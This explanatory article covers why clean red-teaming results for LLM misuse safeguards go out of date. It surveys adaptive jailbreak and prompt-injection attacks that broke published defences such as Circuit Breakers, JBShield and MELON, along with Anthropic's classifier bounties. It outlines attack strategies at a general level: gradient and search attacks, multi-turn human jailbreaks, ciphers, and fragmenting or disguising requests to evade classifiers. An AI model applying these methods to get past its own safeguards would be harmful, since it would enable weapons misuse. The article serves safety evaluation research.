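# How evidence that AI misuse safeguards are robust goes out of date

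## What a clean red-teaming result says, and what can change after it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn things in training that could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers therefore build safeguards, which are measures that stop users from getting harmful help from a model. They test these safeguards by attacking them, by hand or with programs, which is called red teaming. A result is clean when no attack succeeds, or when none works across a whole domain such as biological weapons. Companies cite clean results when they release a model, and regulators have begun to rely on them. But attackers keep learning after the test ends, so a result that was accurate at the time may be a poor guide to the attacks in use a few months later.

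### Safeguards and jailbreaks

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards into three groups. System safeguards prevent people who have access to the model from getting harmful behaviour from it, access safeguards keep dangerous people from using it at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other measures effective over time. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) sketch how a hypothetical developer might combine them. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests. It also uses classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that block requests or answers they classify as harmful. One classifier screens each request, and a second checks the request and answer together. The developer bans users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, and identity checks make it hard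 for them to open new accounts. The developer also pays outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and updates the model and the classifiers every 24 hours to fix them.

A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to give help that its safeguards should have blocked. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines it as a transformation *T* applied to a harmful request *P* that the model would refuse. The attacker sends *T*(*P*) instead of *P*, and the jailbreak succeeds if a judge finds that the model's answer fulfils *P*. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack succeeds.

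The measured jailbreak success rate depends a good deal on the judge. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) had five AI models grade the same answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The success rate was 10.39% when one vote out of five was enough to count an answer as a jailbreak, and 1.37% when all five had to agree.

A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, while a narrow one works on only a few. Teams also define "universal" differently. Clymer and colleagues call a jailbreak universal only if anyone can apply it mechanically to any question and get the same answer that unrestricted access would give. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five domains. "No universal jailbreak found" is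 therefore a weaker finding under the first definition, because fewer attacks qualify.

Red teams also differ in whether they change their attacks based on the results. In a static test, they run a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive attack, they tailor the method to the particular safeguard and refine it over repeated attempts, often using a second AI model to rewrite the prompt after each refusal.

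### What the attacker can see

The attacks a red team can try depend on its access to the system. Access is usually divided into three levels, which come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes what each level allows.

| Access | What the tester can do | Attacks it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Manual attacks, automated trial and error, attacks carried over from other models |
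| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each word | Searches that those probabilities guide |
| White-box | See and alter everything, including the model's parameters | Attacks computed directly from the parameters, and retraining the model to bring out hidden abilities |

Ordinary users of a commercial chatbot have black-box access. White-box testing is still relevant to this setting because it finds weaknesses more efficiently, and a system that withstands it gives stronger assurance. Some researchers count access to output probabilities as black-box, so readers have to check what access a given team had.

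Outside testers seldom get much access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats information and time as separate parts of access. It notes that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Four parts of a clean result

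Timm and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI reported a clean result and stated its terms unusually clearly. In the week of 13 July 2026, they found no universal jailbreak in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They built their attacks from 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. They ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 assembled by experts, and deliberately left out adaptive methods.

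A clean red-teaming result applies only to the named versions of the system, the set of attacks tried, the amount of effort put in and the date of the test.

The same study shows how much effort matters. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random combinations (about 6%) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of the 500 expert combinations (77%). For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from about 2% to 46%. The models, building blocks and test week were the same, and only the skill in combining the blocks differed. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers plot the number of harmful requests fulfilled against the hours a red teamer spends on evasion. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving the red team extra advantages, because a real attacker might put in much more work than a test budget allows.

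The choice of attacks matters just as much. Franco also tested Claude Fable 5, and confirmed jailbreaks on 5.02% of 7,826 harmful requests using an adaptive method that explores a branching tree of prompts. Simple static disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates, succeeded in 0.04% of nearly 47,000 attempts. This doesn't contradict the FAR.AI result, because Franco counted individual requests across ten kinds of harm, while Timm and colleagues counted techniques that unlock a whole domain and excluded the kind of attack that did best in Franco's study.

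Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security vendor's laboratory, points out that a measured harm rate changes with the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling, even if the model stays the same. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recorded attack results together with the target model, the judge, the access and the number of attempts allowed. When a study omitted those details, they kept only a narrower, qualitative claim from it.

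### Why the best known attack can only improve

Suppose the system stays exactly as it was on the test date, and hold the attacker's budget, the list of harmful requests and the scoring rule fixed as well. Let *A*(*t*) be the set of attack methods that are public at time *t*, and let *r*(*a*) be the true success rate of method *a* against this system within this budget. An attacker who knows the literature can achieve

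*M*(*t*) = the maximum of *r*(*a*) over all *a* in *A*(*t*).

Nobody can unpublish a method, so *A*(*t*) only gains members. Adding members to a set cannot lower its maximum, so *M*(*t*) can only rise or stay level.

For example, a red team might test a model with all four methods known at the time, and a fifth might appear three months later.

| Method | Public at the test date? | Success rate |
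|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0% |
| B | Yes | 0% |
| C | Yes | 1% |
| D | Yes | 2% |
| E | No, published three months later | 60% |

*M* rises from 2% on the test date to 60% three months later, although the model has not changed and the test report is still accurate. The maximum is the right summary because attackers can choose the method that works best. The average over methods rises from 0.75% to only 12.6%, which understates what an attacker using method E can do. If method E had scored 0%, the average would have fallen to 0.6% without anyone being safer.

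The argument establishes only the direction of change, not its speed, and many new methods turn out worse than the old ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that success rates of attacks on safeguards have been falling, though they remain relatively high. This is consistent with the argument, because that trend runs across successive systems with better safeguards, whereas *M*(*t*) follows one system that nobody improves.

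A method can also get stronger while keeping the same name. Franco's tree search uses an attacking AI model to write the prompts, and between two rounds of testing he replaced that model because it was no longer the strongest available. For this purpose, the same published algorithm with a better model counts as a new member of the set.

### Three ways attackers gain

Most obviously, researchers and hobbyists invent new attack methods. The table of representative attacks in Xu and colleagues' survey lists nine from 2023, 17 from 2024 and eight from 2025, so a test at the end of 2023 could have used only nine of the 34. The yearly counts don't measure the pace of invention, because Xu and colleagues chose which attacks to include. Most of the 34 need only black-box access.

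Attacks also transfer from one model to another, so a safeguard can become less effective because of work that wasn't aimed at it. Someone can develop an attack on a model whose parameters they can freely download and inspect, then try it on a commercial model that shows only its answers. Often the idea behind the attack transfers rather than the exact wording. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public prompts they collected because they expected developers to have patched the exact texts but left the underlying mechanism usable.

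The remaining route is the spread of jailbreaks among users, which need not raise *M*(*t*). Clymer and colleagues point out that release opens a model to a far larger pool of people, some of whom will find jailbreaks and share them without meaning any harm. A technique that took a specialist three weeks to discover may take the next person a few minutes to copy. If the original result was an estimate of effort, such as "40 hours of expert work per jailbreak", spread can make it out of date even when the best attack has not improved.

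### When the safeguard itself changes

The reasoning so far assumes a fixed system, but real systems rarely stay the same. Developers retrain models, adjust classifiers and patch holes, sometimes daily. After such a change, the old result describes a system that people no longer use, and the growing-maximum argument does not establish whether the new one is stronger or weaker.

A newer model can be more or less robust than the one before it. On the two attack families that Franco ran in full against three Anthropic models, the success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for the newer Fable 5.1. The last comparison needs some caution because the attacking model changed between those rounds, and Franco defends the direction of the difference but not its size. Fable 5 also left far more of the hostile prompts unanswered, which lowers the attack success rate without making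 its answers any safer. But under tree search, the success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.17% for Fable 5 to 5.49% for Fable 5.1. Timm and colleagues found similarly mixed results for xAI's models. Their experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but they found at least as many in the newer version as in the older one in each of the other four domains.

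Either a new version or a month of new attack methods is therefore enough reason to run a new test.

### Outdated results and underpowered tests

When a later team breaks a safeguard that once had a clean result, the original test was often underpowered, meaning it was too weak even for the attacks available when it was run. A result is outdated only if it was sound for the attacks available at the time but no longer reflects what attackers can do.

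The notation above separates the two. Let *m* be the best success rate that the testers observed. The distance between their figure and today's reality is

*M*(now) − *m* = [*M*(now) − *M*(test date)] + [*M*(test date) − *m*].

The first bracket measures ageing, and the second measures the weakness of the test. The example can be extended with a method F, which was public before the test and would have scored 35%, but which the red team never ran. The red team reported 2%, and attackers now reach 60%, a gap of 58 percentage points. Ageing accounts for 25 of those points (60 − 35), and the other 33 (35 − 2) were already there on the day of the test.

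A test can lack power because it has too few trials. By Kaur's calculation, if harmful answers turn up at a rate of one in 100, a tester needs 299 clean trials to bring the chance of missing them below 5%. At rates around one in 1,000, a clean run of 520 prompts multiplies the odds that a system has that rate, rather than half that rate, by only 0.77. Running more trials of a weak attack is an inefficient way to fix this. In Kaur's illustrative example, a stronger campaign would break an unsafe system nine times in ten and a safe one only one time in ten. If that campaign fails to break the system once, the result is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts from the ordinary benchmark.

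Kaur's arithmetic covers only the attacks a tester runs. No number of clean trials with methods A to D would have revealed method F, so the power of a test depends on the choice of attacks, the tester's access and the days allowed as much as on the sample size.

A developer can renew an outdated result by repeating the same procedure with the newer attacks added, but an underpowered test needs replacing with a better one. Repeating an underpowered test every quarter produces clean results that have recent dates but miss the same weaknesses, which is arguably worse than having one old result that everyone knows to be old. A validity period, the time for which people may rely on a result before renewing it, makes sense only for a test that was strong enough to begin with.

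One can tell the cases apart afterwards by asking whether the attack that broke the safeguard was feasible on the test date. Some cases will be borderline, because many new attacks combine old ideas. But in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, by adapting existing attack ideas to each one. This suggests that the original tests were underpowered.

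## Twelve published defences attacked again in 2025

### The precedent in image recognition

Nasr and colleagues' findings in language models had a precedent in image recognition. An image classifier that labels a photograph correctly can mislabel a copy altered too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples, and in the mid-2010s several groups proposed ways to detect them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods from seven recent papers and bypassed all of them. Many of the methods failed even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence. To bypass all ten, they gave the attack algorithm a different mathematical objective for each defence.

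Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke a further group of published defences in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues broke another group in 2020. Nasr and colleagues, whose team includes Carlini and Tramèr, write that variants of simple, known attacks regularly defeated image defences published at the field's top conferences.

Language models made this kind of checking harder. In image recognition, an algorithm could break most defences with little computation or human help, but the equivalent algorithms for language models are slow and unreliable. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used white-box attack from 2023, adds a string of characters to a harmful request and improves it over 500 steps of 512 queries each, a total of 256,000 queries for a string of 20 tokens (words or parts of words). Skilled people often do better by trial and error, but their time is expensive. So most developers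 tested their defences against fixed lists of old attack prompts, or ran a generic algorithm with little computation and without adapting it to the defence.

The first large re-test of language-model defences in 2025 came in April, when Zhan, Fang and colleagues adapted attacks to eight defences and got past each one more than half the time (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, 2025).

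### The defences and the attackers

Nasr and colleagues published a re-test in October 2025, and it appeared at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, in 2026. They picked 12 well-known defences from four families to cover a wide range of techniques.

| Family | How it works | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds wording to the model's instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO |
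| Training | Trains the model further to resist attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign |
| Filtering | Uses a separate classifier to flag suspicious text | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor |
| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON |

Of the twelve defences, only RPO and Circuit Breakers faced jailbreaks. The other ten faced prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page so that a model working for someone else will follow them. There is therefore less evidence about safeguards against misuse by the user than if all twelve had faced jailbreaks, although the methods of attack are much the same in both cases.

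Nasr and colleagues also left out prompt-injection defences that fix the model's plan before it reads any outside text. They excluded these because hidden instructions can't change a plan that already exists, so their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios. Fixing the plan first can't protect against misuse, because the person making the harmful request also sets the task.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. The gradient attack computes changes to the prompt directly from the model's parameters, and they used it only on RPO. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a second language model proposes prompts and learns from the score each one receives. This attacker had 32 sessions of five attempts for each test item, and it could read the methods section of the paper that described the defence. In the search attack, a language model rewrites the more promising earlier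 attempts, with a limit of 800 queries. For each defence, the team chose the automated attack they thought most likely to work. They also checked the successes by hand, because the reinforcement-learning attacker sometimes raised its score without breaking the defence.

The fourth kind of attacker was human. More than 500 people entered an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They typed in text, watched what the model did and tried again, without knowing which defence, if any, was in place. They beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search attack also tried, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Most individual submissions failed, but a low success rate per attempt is little protection when hundreds of people can keep trying. On the challenge that used MELON, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded against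 any of the six models.

### Static and adaptive scores

The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which try to keep the model's attention on the user's instructions, but search-based attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The attack on StruQ succeeded in every case tested. The attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

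Nasr and colleagues also ran one fixed attack template and the search attack on the same models, with and without each defence. The table gives the success rates for two of those models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
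| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The first row, GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, is the most informative. Every static attack failed, but the search attack succeeded in three out of four scenarios. A developer who added any of these seven defences to GPT-5 Mini and then ran the static test would have measured a 0% attack success rate that had nothing to do with the defence.

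The static test could show an improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where PIGuard and MELON both cut the attack success rate from 30% to 0%. The search attack still succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and 89% against MELON. Even a real improvement on the static test was therefore a poor guide to how well a defence would hold up against an adaptive attacker.

Some defences helped even against adaptive attacks. Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard cut it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger attack budget would also have produced a high success rate on GPT-5 Mini, but this is a prediction. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

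### Circuit Breakers from June 2024 to October 2025

Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced Circuit Breakers in June 2024, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, as a defence that would hold against attacks it had not been trained on. At least four outside teams have since attacked it, so this claim can be traced over time.

As a language model processes text, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called representations. Zou and colleagues retrained the model so that its representations of harmful answers would no longer resemble the original ones. If *h* is the original model's representation of a harmful text and *h′* the retrained model's, one part of the training penalty is

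max(0, cos(*h*, *h′*)),

which falls to zero once the two are at right angles. A second part, the distance ‖*h* − *h′*‖ measured on harmless text, keeps the model's ordinary behaviour close to what it was. A model trained this way should break off into a refusal or nonsense when it begins a harmful answer, whatever prompt led it there.

The first results were strong, and they came from a broader test than most. On Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average success rate over nine attacks and a condition with no attack fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The highest remaining rate, 9.6%, came from an embedding attack, a white-box method that adjusts the numbers fed into the model instead of choosing words. For Cygnet, a version of the same model with further protections, the rate was 7.9% on the embedding attack and 0% in every other condition. Zou and colleagues limited their claim to single-turn conversations,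 in which the attacker sends one message and reads one answer.

The company Gray Swan AI then released code and models, and Thompson and Sklar found weaknesses within days (*Breaking Circuit Breakers*, 2024). By their account, all the attacks in the original test pushed the model to begin its reply in the same way, by cheerfully agreeing to help. The model was moderately vulnerable when they aimed for a different opening. Their newest white-box method, which uses the model's internal activity as a guide, broke it easily. They also found that the retrained model refused 38.5% of a set of harmless prompts, up from 4%.

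Zou and colleagues had measured the embedding attack's success rate at 9.6% on the Llama model and 15.7% on a model from the French company Mistral. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (July 2024), Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to the attack and reached 100% on both. The attack requires access that users of closed commercial models don't have, and Zou and colleagues had themselves called the embedding attack unrealistically strong.

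In August 2024, Li, Han and colleagues gave experienced red teamers 240 harmful requests to try using only a chat window, with no limit on the number of turns (*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*). Up to three people tried each request, working separately for at most 30 minutes each. Against Cygnet they succeeded on 70.4% of the requests, and a successful attack took 16.5 minutes on average. Li and colleagues compared this with three automated attacks, for each of which Zou and colleagues had reported a 0% success rate. The red teamers also succeeded more often against Cygnet than against the plain Circuit Breakers model, although Cygnet had looked stronger in the automated tests.

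Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of numbers directly. The human attackers had several turns and cost far more, while some of the automated attacks had access to the model's parameters. But the human figure is arguably more relevant to misuse, because ordinary users work through a chat window.

Three teams had already published ways to bypass Circuit Breakers when Zou and colleagues presented it at the NeurIPS conference on 13 December 2024. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack reached a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues had used. The attack's scoring used the probabilities that the model gave to particular words, so the attacker needed grey-box access.

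### JBShield in 2026

A more recent case shows that a test described as adaptive can still be weak. JBShield checks inside the model for two signals, one for harmful content and one for a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both exceed a threshold. Its developers tested it on Llama-3-8B with GCG-based attacks they had modified to target those signals, and reported an attack success rate of 0%.

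Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, noticed that an attacker has to suppress only one of the two signals. They changed GCG's objective accordingly, and their attack had an average success rate of 46.2% across five configurations, with a maximum of 53.4%. Against the full system, which adds a step to counter the jailbreak, the maximum was 30.7%. Recalibrating the detector with more examples did not fix the problem. The attack needs white-box access, and the tests covered one fairly small model, so the figures don't show how well the attack would work on a commercial chatbot.

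JBShield's developers had adapted their attack to weaken the harmful-content signal while strengthening the jailbreak signal. Strengthening the jailbreak signal helped the detector, which needs both. An outside team with a reason to break the system found a more useful target. Derya and Sunar also propose a defence, on which their best adaptive attack succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times the computation. Like JBShield's 0%, that figure comes from the defence's designers, so it deserves the same caution until someone else has tried to break the defence.

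### One message or many

Li and colleagues found that 92% of the successful human jailbreaks on HarmBench took more than one turn. This may be because an attacker can lead a conversation gradually towards the harmful request, or because they can learn from each refusal and try something else.

Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, isolate the second. In their benchmark of 21 scenarios for AI agents, one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker sees the defender's earlier answers, but the defender sees each message without the previous ones. The attack success rate was between 0% and 1% on the first message alone, and between 8.3% and 19.0% over all 15 rounds. The scenarios, models and scoring stayed the same, which makes this a cleaner comparison than most.

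Pooling the attempts of three attacking models yielded up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single attacker found. Overall success rates also obscured severe weaknesses in particular scenarios. Attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time overall against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4, but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 7% against GPT-5.4.

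Cisco, which sells security products, compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, single-turn attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time and multi-turn attacks 73%. Multi-turn attacks raised the success rate from low single digits to nearly 25% on GPT-5.4 and to between 11% and 16% on Anthropic's Claude models.

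Amazon's three Nova models showed the opposite pattern, with multi-turn attacks succeeding less often than single-turn ones. Nova 2 Lite had a fairly high single-turn rate, but its multi-turn rate of about 8% was the lowest of all 15 models. An attacker who may send many messages can always stop after one, so for the same requests, the best multi-turn attack must do at least as well as the best single-turn attack. Either Cisco's two sets of requests differed in difficulty, or its multi-turn attacks missed weaknesses that the single-turn attacks had found. Multi-turn tests can therefore miss weaknesses too, and a developer who used only one kind of test would lose information.

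### How much of the gap is ageing

The evidence mostly suggests that the jump from near zero to above 90% happened because the original tests were too weak, so it is not a good measure of how fast robustness results go out of date. Nasr and colleagues relied on existing attack ideas, and when they reviewed the strategies their search had found, they noticed none that was completely new to the literature or the internet.

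Circuit Breakers reported an observed rate of *m* = 9.6% for the embedding attack on Llama, and a modified version of that attack reached 100% the following month. The three changes to the attack were probably already feasible in June 2024. If so, *M*(test date) was about 100%, and weak testing rather than ageing accounts for the whole gap of about 90 percentage points.

The human result fits the same reading. Li and colleagues cite Crescendo, a multi-turn jailbreak published in April 2024, two months before the Circuit Breakers paper. Zou and colleagues could have hired people to hold long conversations with Cygnet, though this would have cost much more than the automated tests. They had also said they were concerned with single-turn conversations, so anyone who took their result as evidence about ordinary chatbot use was extending it beyond its stated scope.

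Still, some of the gap is probably due to ageing. Thompson and Sklar's white-box method was new in July 2024, so Zou and colleagues could hardly have tried it in June. Nasr and colleagues' search attack used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its prompts, and red teams in 2024 had no model that good. By convention, an old algorithm with a better model counts as a new method, so this part of the improvement is also due to ageing. Its size is unknown, but one could estimate it by repeating the search with an attacking model from 2024 and comparing the two success rates.

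Even a static test that a team runs today can miss weaknesses because its list of attacks is old. The prompts on the list worked against some earlier model when they were published, and developers have since had time to train newer models to resist them. GPT-5 Mini's score of 0% without any defence may partly reflect such training.

These cases are weaker evidence than they seem of how long a sound result lasts. Outside teams overturned the broad reading of the first Circuit Breakers paper's result within about two months, mostly with methods that already existed when the paper came out. The 16 months between that paper and the 100% attack success rate reported in October 2025 therefore don't measure how long the result held.

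### The objection about computing power

Developers of these defences could fairly object that the attackers had advantages few real users have. Nasr and colleagues assume an adversary with a large amount of computing power, and say they did not set out to measure how hard any defence is to break. Their gradient attack had full access to the model. Their search attack received the confidence scores of the filters it was trying to evade, and their reinforcement-learning attacker had access to information about each defence beforehand. A safeguard that fails under those conditions might still stop nearly everyone who tries to misuse a product.

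They reply that computer security has long judged a system by assuming that the attacker knows its design and has ample resources. Otherwise, a good result may reflect a weak attacker rather than a strong defence. They accept that a defence can legitimately rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does. But no one can muster enough computation to break good encryption, and they would not call a defence secure if it could be defeated by running a group of rented processors for 24 hours, which many people could do.

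The objection about full access is weak for these 12 defences. Only RPO faced the gradient attack, which succeeded 96% of the time, and the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded slightly more often, at 98%. The people in the competition could see only the models' behaviour, and they still beat every challenge.

The objection about effort is harder to dismiss. Safeguards against misuse can be useful without being unbreakable, because an attack that takes weeks of expert work will put off many people. If a success rate is measured without regard to effort, a developer can't tell from it how many users could reproduce the attack. Nasr and colleagues do report how many queries the search attack needed. The median number before the first success ranged from 13 to 110 across combinations of model and defence, excluding scenarios where the search never succeeded. These are small numbers for a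 program that sends queries automatically. But Nasr and colleagues tested each defence in isolation, whereas deployed products often add account monitoring and bans. An attacker who needs 110 attempts is far more exposed to those measures than one who needs 13.

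## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Most of the twelve defences had faced only weak tests before Nasr and colleagues attacked them. Anthropic ran much harder tests on its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It offered hundreds of people prizes for breaking them, and published the hours spent, the criterion for success and much of what went wrong. Anthropic has rebuilt the classifiers several times since early 2025, so each test result applies to one version and is only indirect evidence about the next.

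### Training classifiers from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers trained on data generated from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that separates permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, from restricted content, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes questions in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to each. Programs then produce more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The classifiers also train on harmless text from contractors to learn what to let through. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new training data without waiting for real examples.

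The first generation had two classifiers. An input classifier checks the request. An output classifier follows the answer as the model writes it and estimates, after every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. For an answer of *T* tokens with the label *y* (1 if harmful, 0 if not), the training penalty is

λ · *L*(next token) + Σ BCE(*y*, *p*(*T′*)), summed over *T′* = 1, …, *T*,

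where *p*(*T′*) is the estimate after *T′* tokens and BCE is the standard penalty for a wrong probability. The sum penalises errors at every position, so the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer early. The other term is the ordinary penalty for mispredicting the next token, and it keeps the training stable. Once the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

### The invited bug bounty

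Sharma and colleagues ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the faults they report, on a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten harmful CBRN questions they were given. An answer passed if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

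None of the 113 reports had answers to all ten questions, and nine had answers to more than six. Under a stricter criterion, which required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report had answers to more than five, though the most successful participant reached six by combining several jailbreaks. Anthropic paid $95,000 for partial successes and survey responses. The central estimate of the effort is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The published figure of "over 3,000 hours" is near the lower end of that interval, but it still depends on self-reported hours.

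One reported jailbreak did seem to unlock everything. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software fault that let up to 128 further tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer, and they didn't count it. Excluding it is fair when judging the classifiers alone, but less reassuring for anyone relying on the whole system, because the user would still have received the text.

The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, because a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions also exposes a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose this goal because, they argue, a non-expert needs reliable help with nearly every step of a long process. If each of ten steps had an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But the steps may not be independent,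 and an attacker can retry or switch jailbreaks between questions, so the partial results matter more than the headline suggested.

The larger problem with this result is that the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, so the company could never have sold it.

### The practical version and the public demonstration

Sharma and colleagues then built a version with smaller classifiers and a constitution about chemical weapons. They tested it only with automated attacks. Anthropic's public account, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 86% of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by 23.7%. No single way of disguising the text got the model to answer all ten test questions, and Sharma and colleagues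 took this as a sign that this version also protected against universal jailbreaks.

Anthropic opened a public demonstration on 3 February 2025, the day it announced the work. Anyone could try to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over seven days, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats, roughly 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

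The demonstration was easier than real misuse in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix the vulnerabilities those users found.

Even so, the successful participants used familiar techniques such as ciphers, role-play and harmless-sounding substitutes for chemical names. All of these were available when Anthropic ran its automated evaluation, but the 10,000 generated prompts missed what participants found in a week of public attacks. The evaluation was therefore weak evidence about universal jailbreaks.

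### The next generation, January 2026

Anthropic put Constitutional Classifiers into production in 2025. Its report *Activating ASL3 protections* describes them as one part of an approach that also includes detecting jailbreaks and repeatedly improving the defences. In it, Anthropic accepted that the protections' effectiveness might change and promised to keep checking it. Anthropic also ran another bounty on a version it hadn't yet released, and gave the British and American government institutes access to its systems at several stages of development.

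*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses that further testing had exposed in the older design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through innocent text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that never saw the question. Such attacks also made the model's answers worse. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that someone could find one that degrades the answers less.

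Anthropic replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange" classifier, which judges the answer together with the question. To save money, it added a cheaper classifier that checks each exchange first and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. In the final version, a probe does this first check. It is a simple formula that estimates harmfulness from numbers the guarded model already computes, so running it takes almost no extra compute. For the exchanges the probe passes on, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the exchange classifier's.

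Cunningham and colleagues ran a bounty on each version, using eight questions and the half-detail criterion. They call a jailbreak high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of the eight.

| Version | Model guarded | Queries by red teamers | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
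| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The final version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attack. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic during a month-long trial, and Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that it adds about 1% to the computing required. The improvement over 2025 in computing use and needless refusals is large and well supported.

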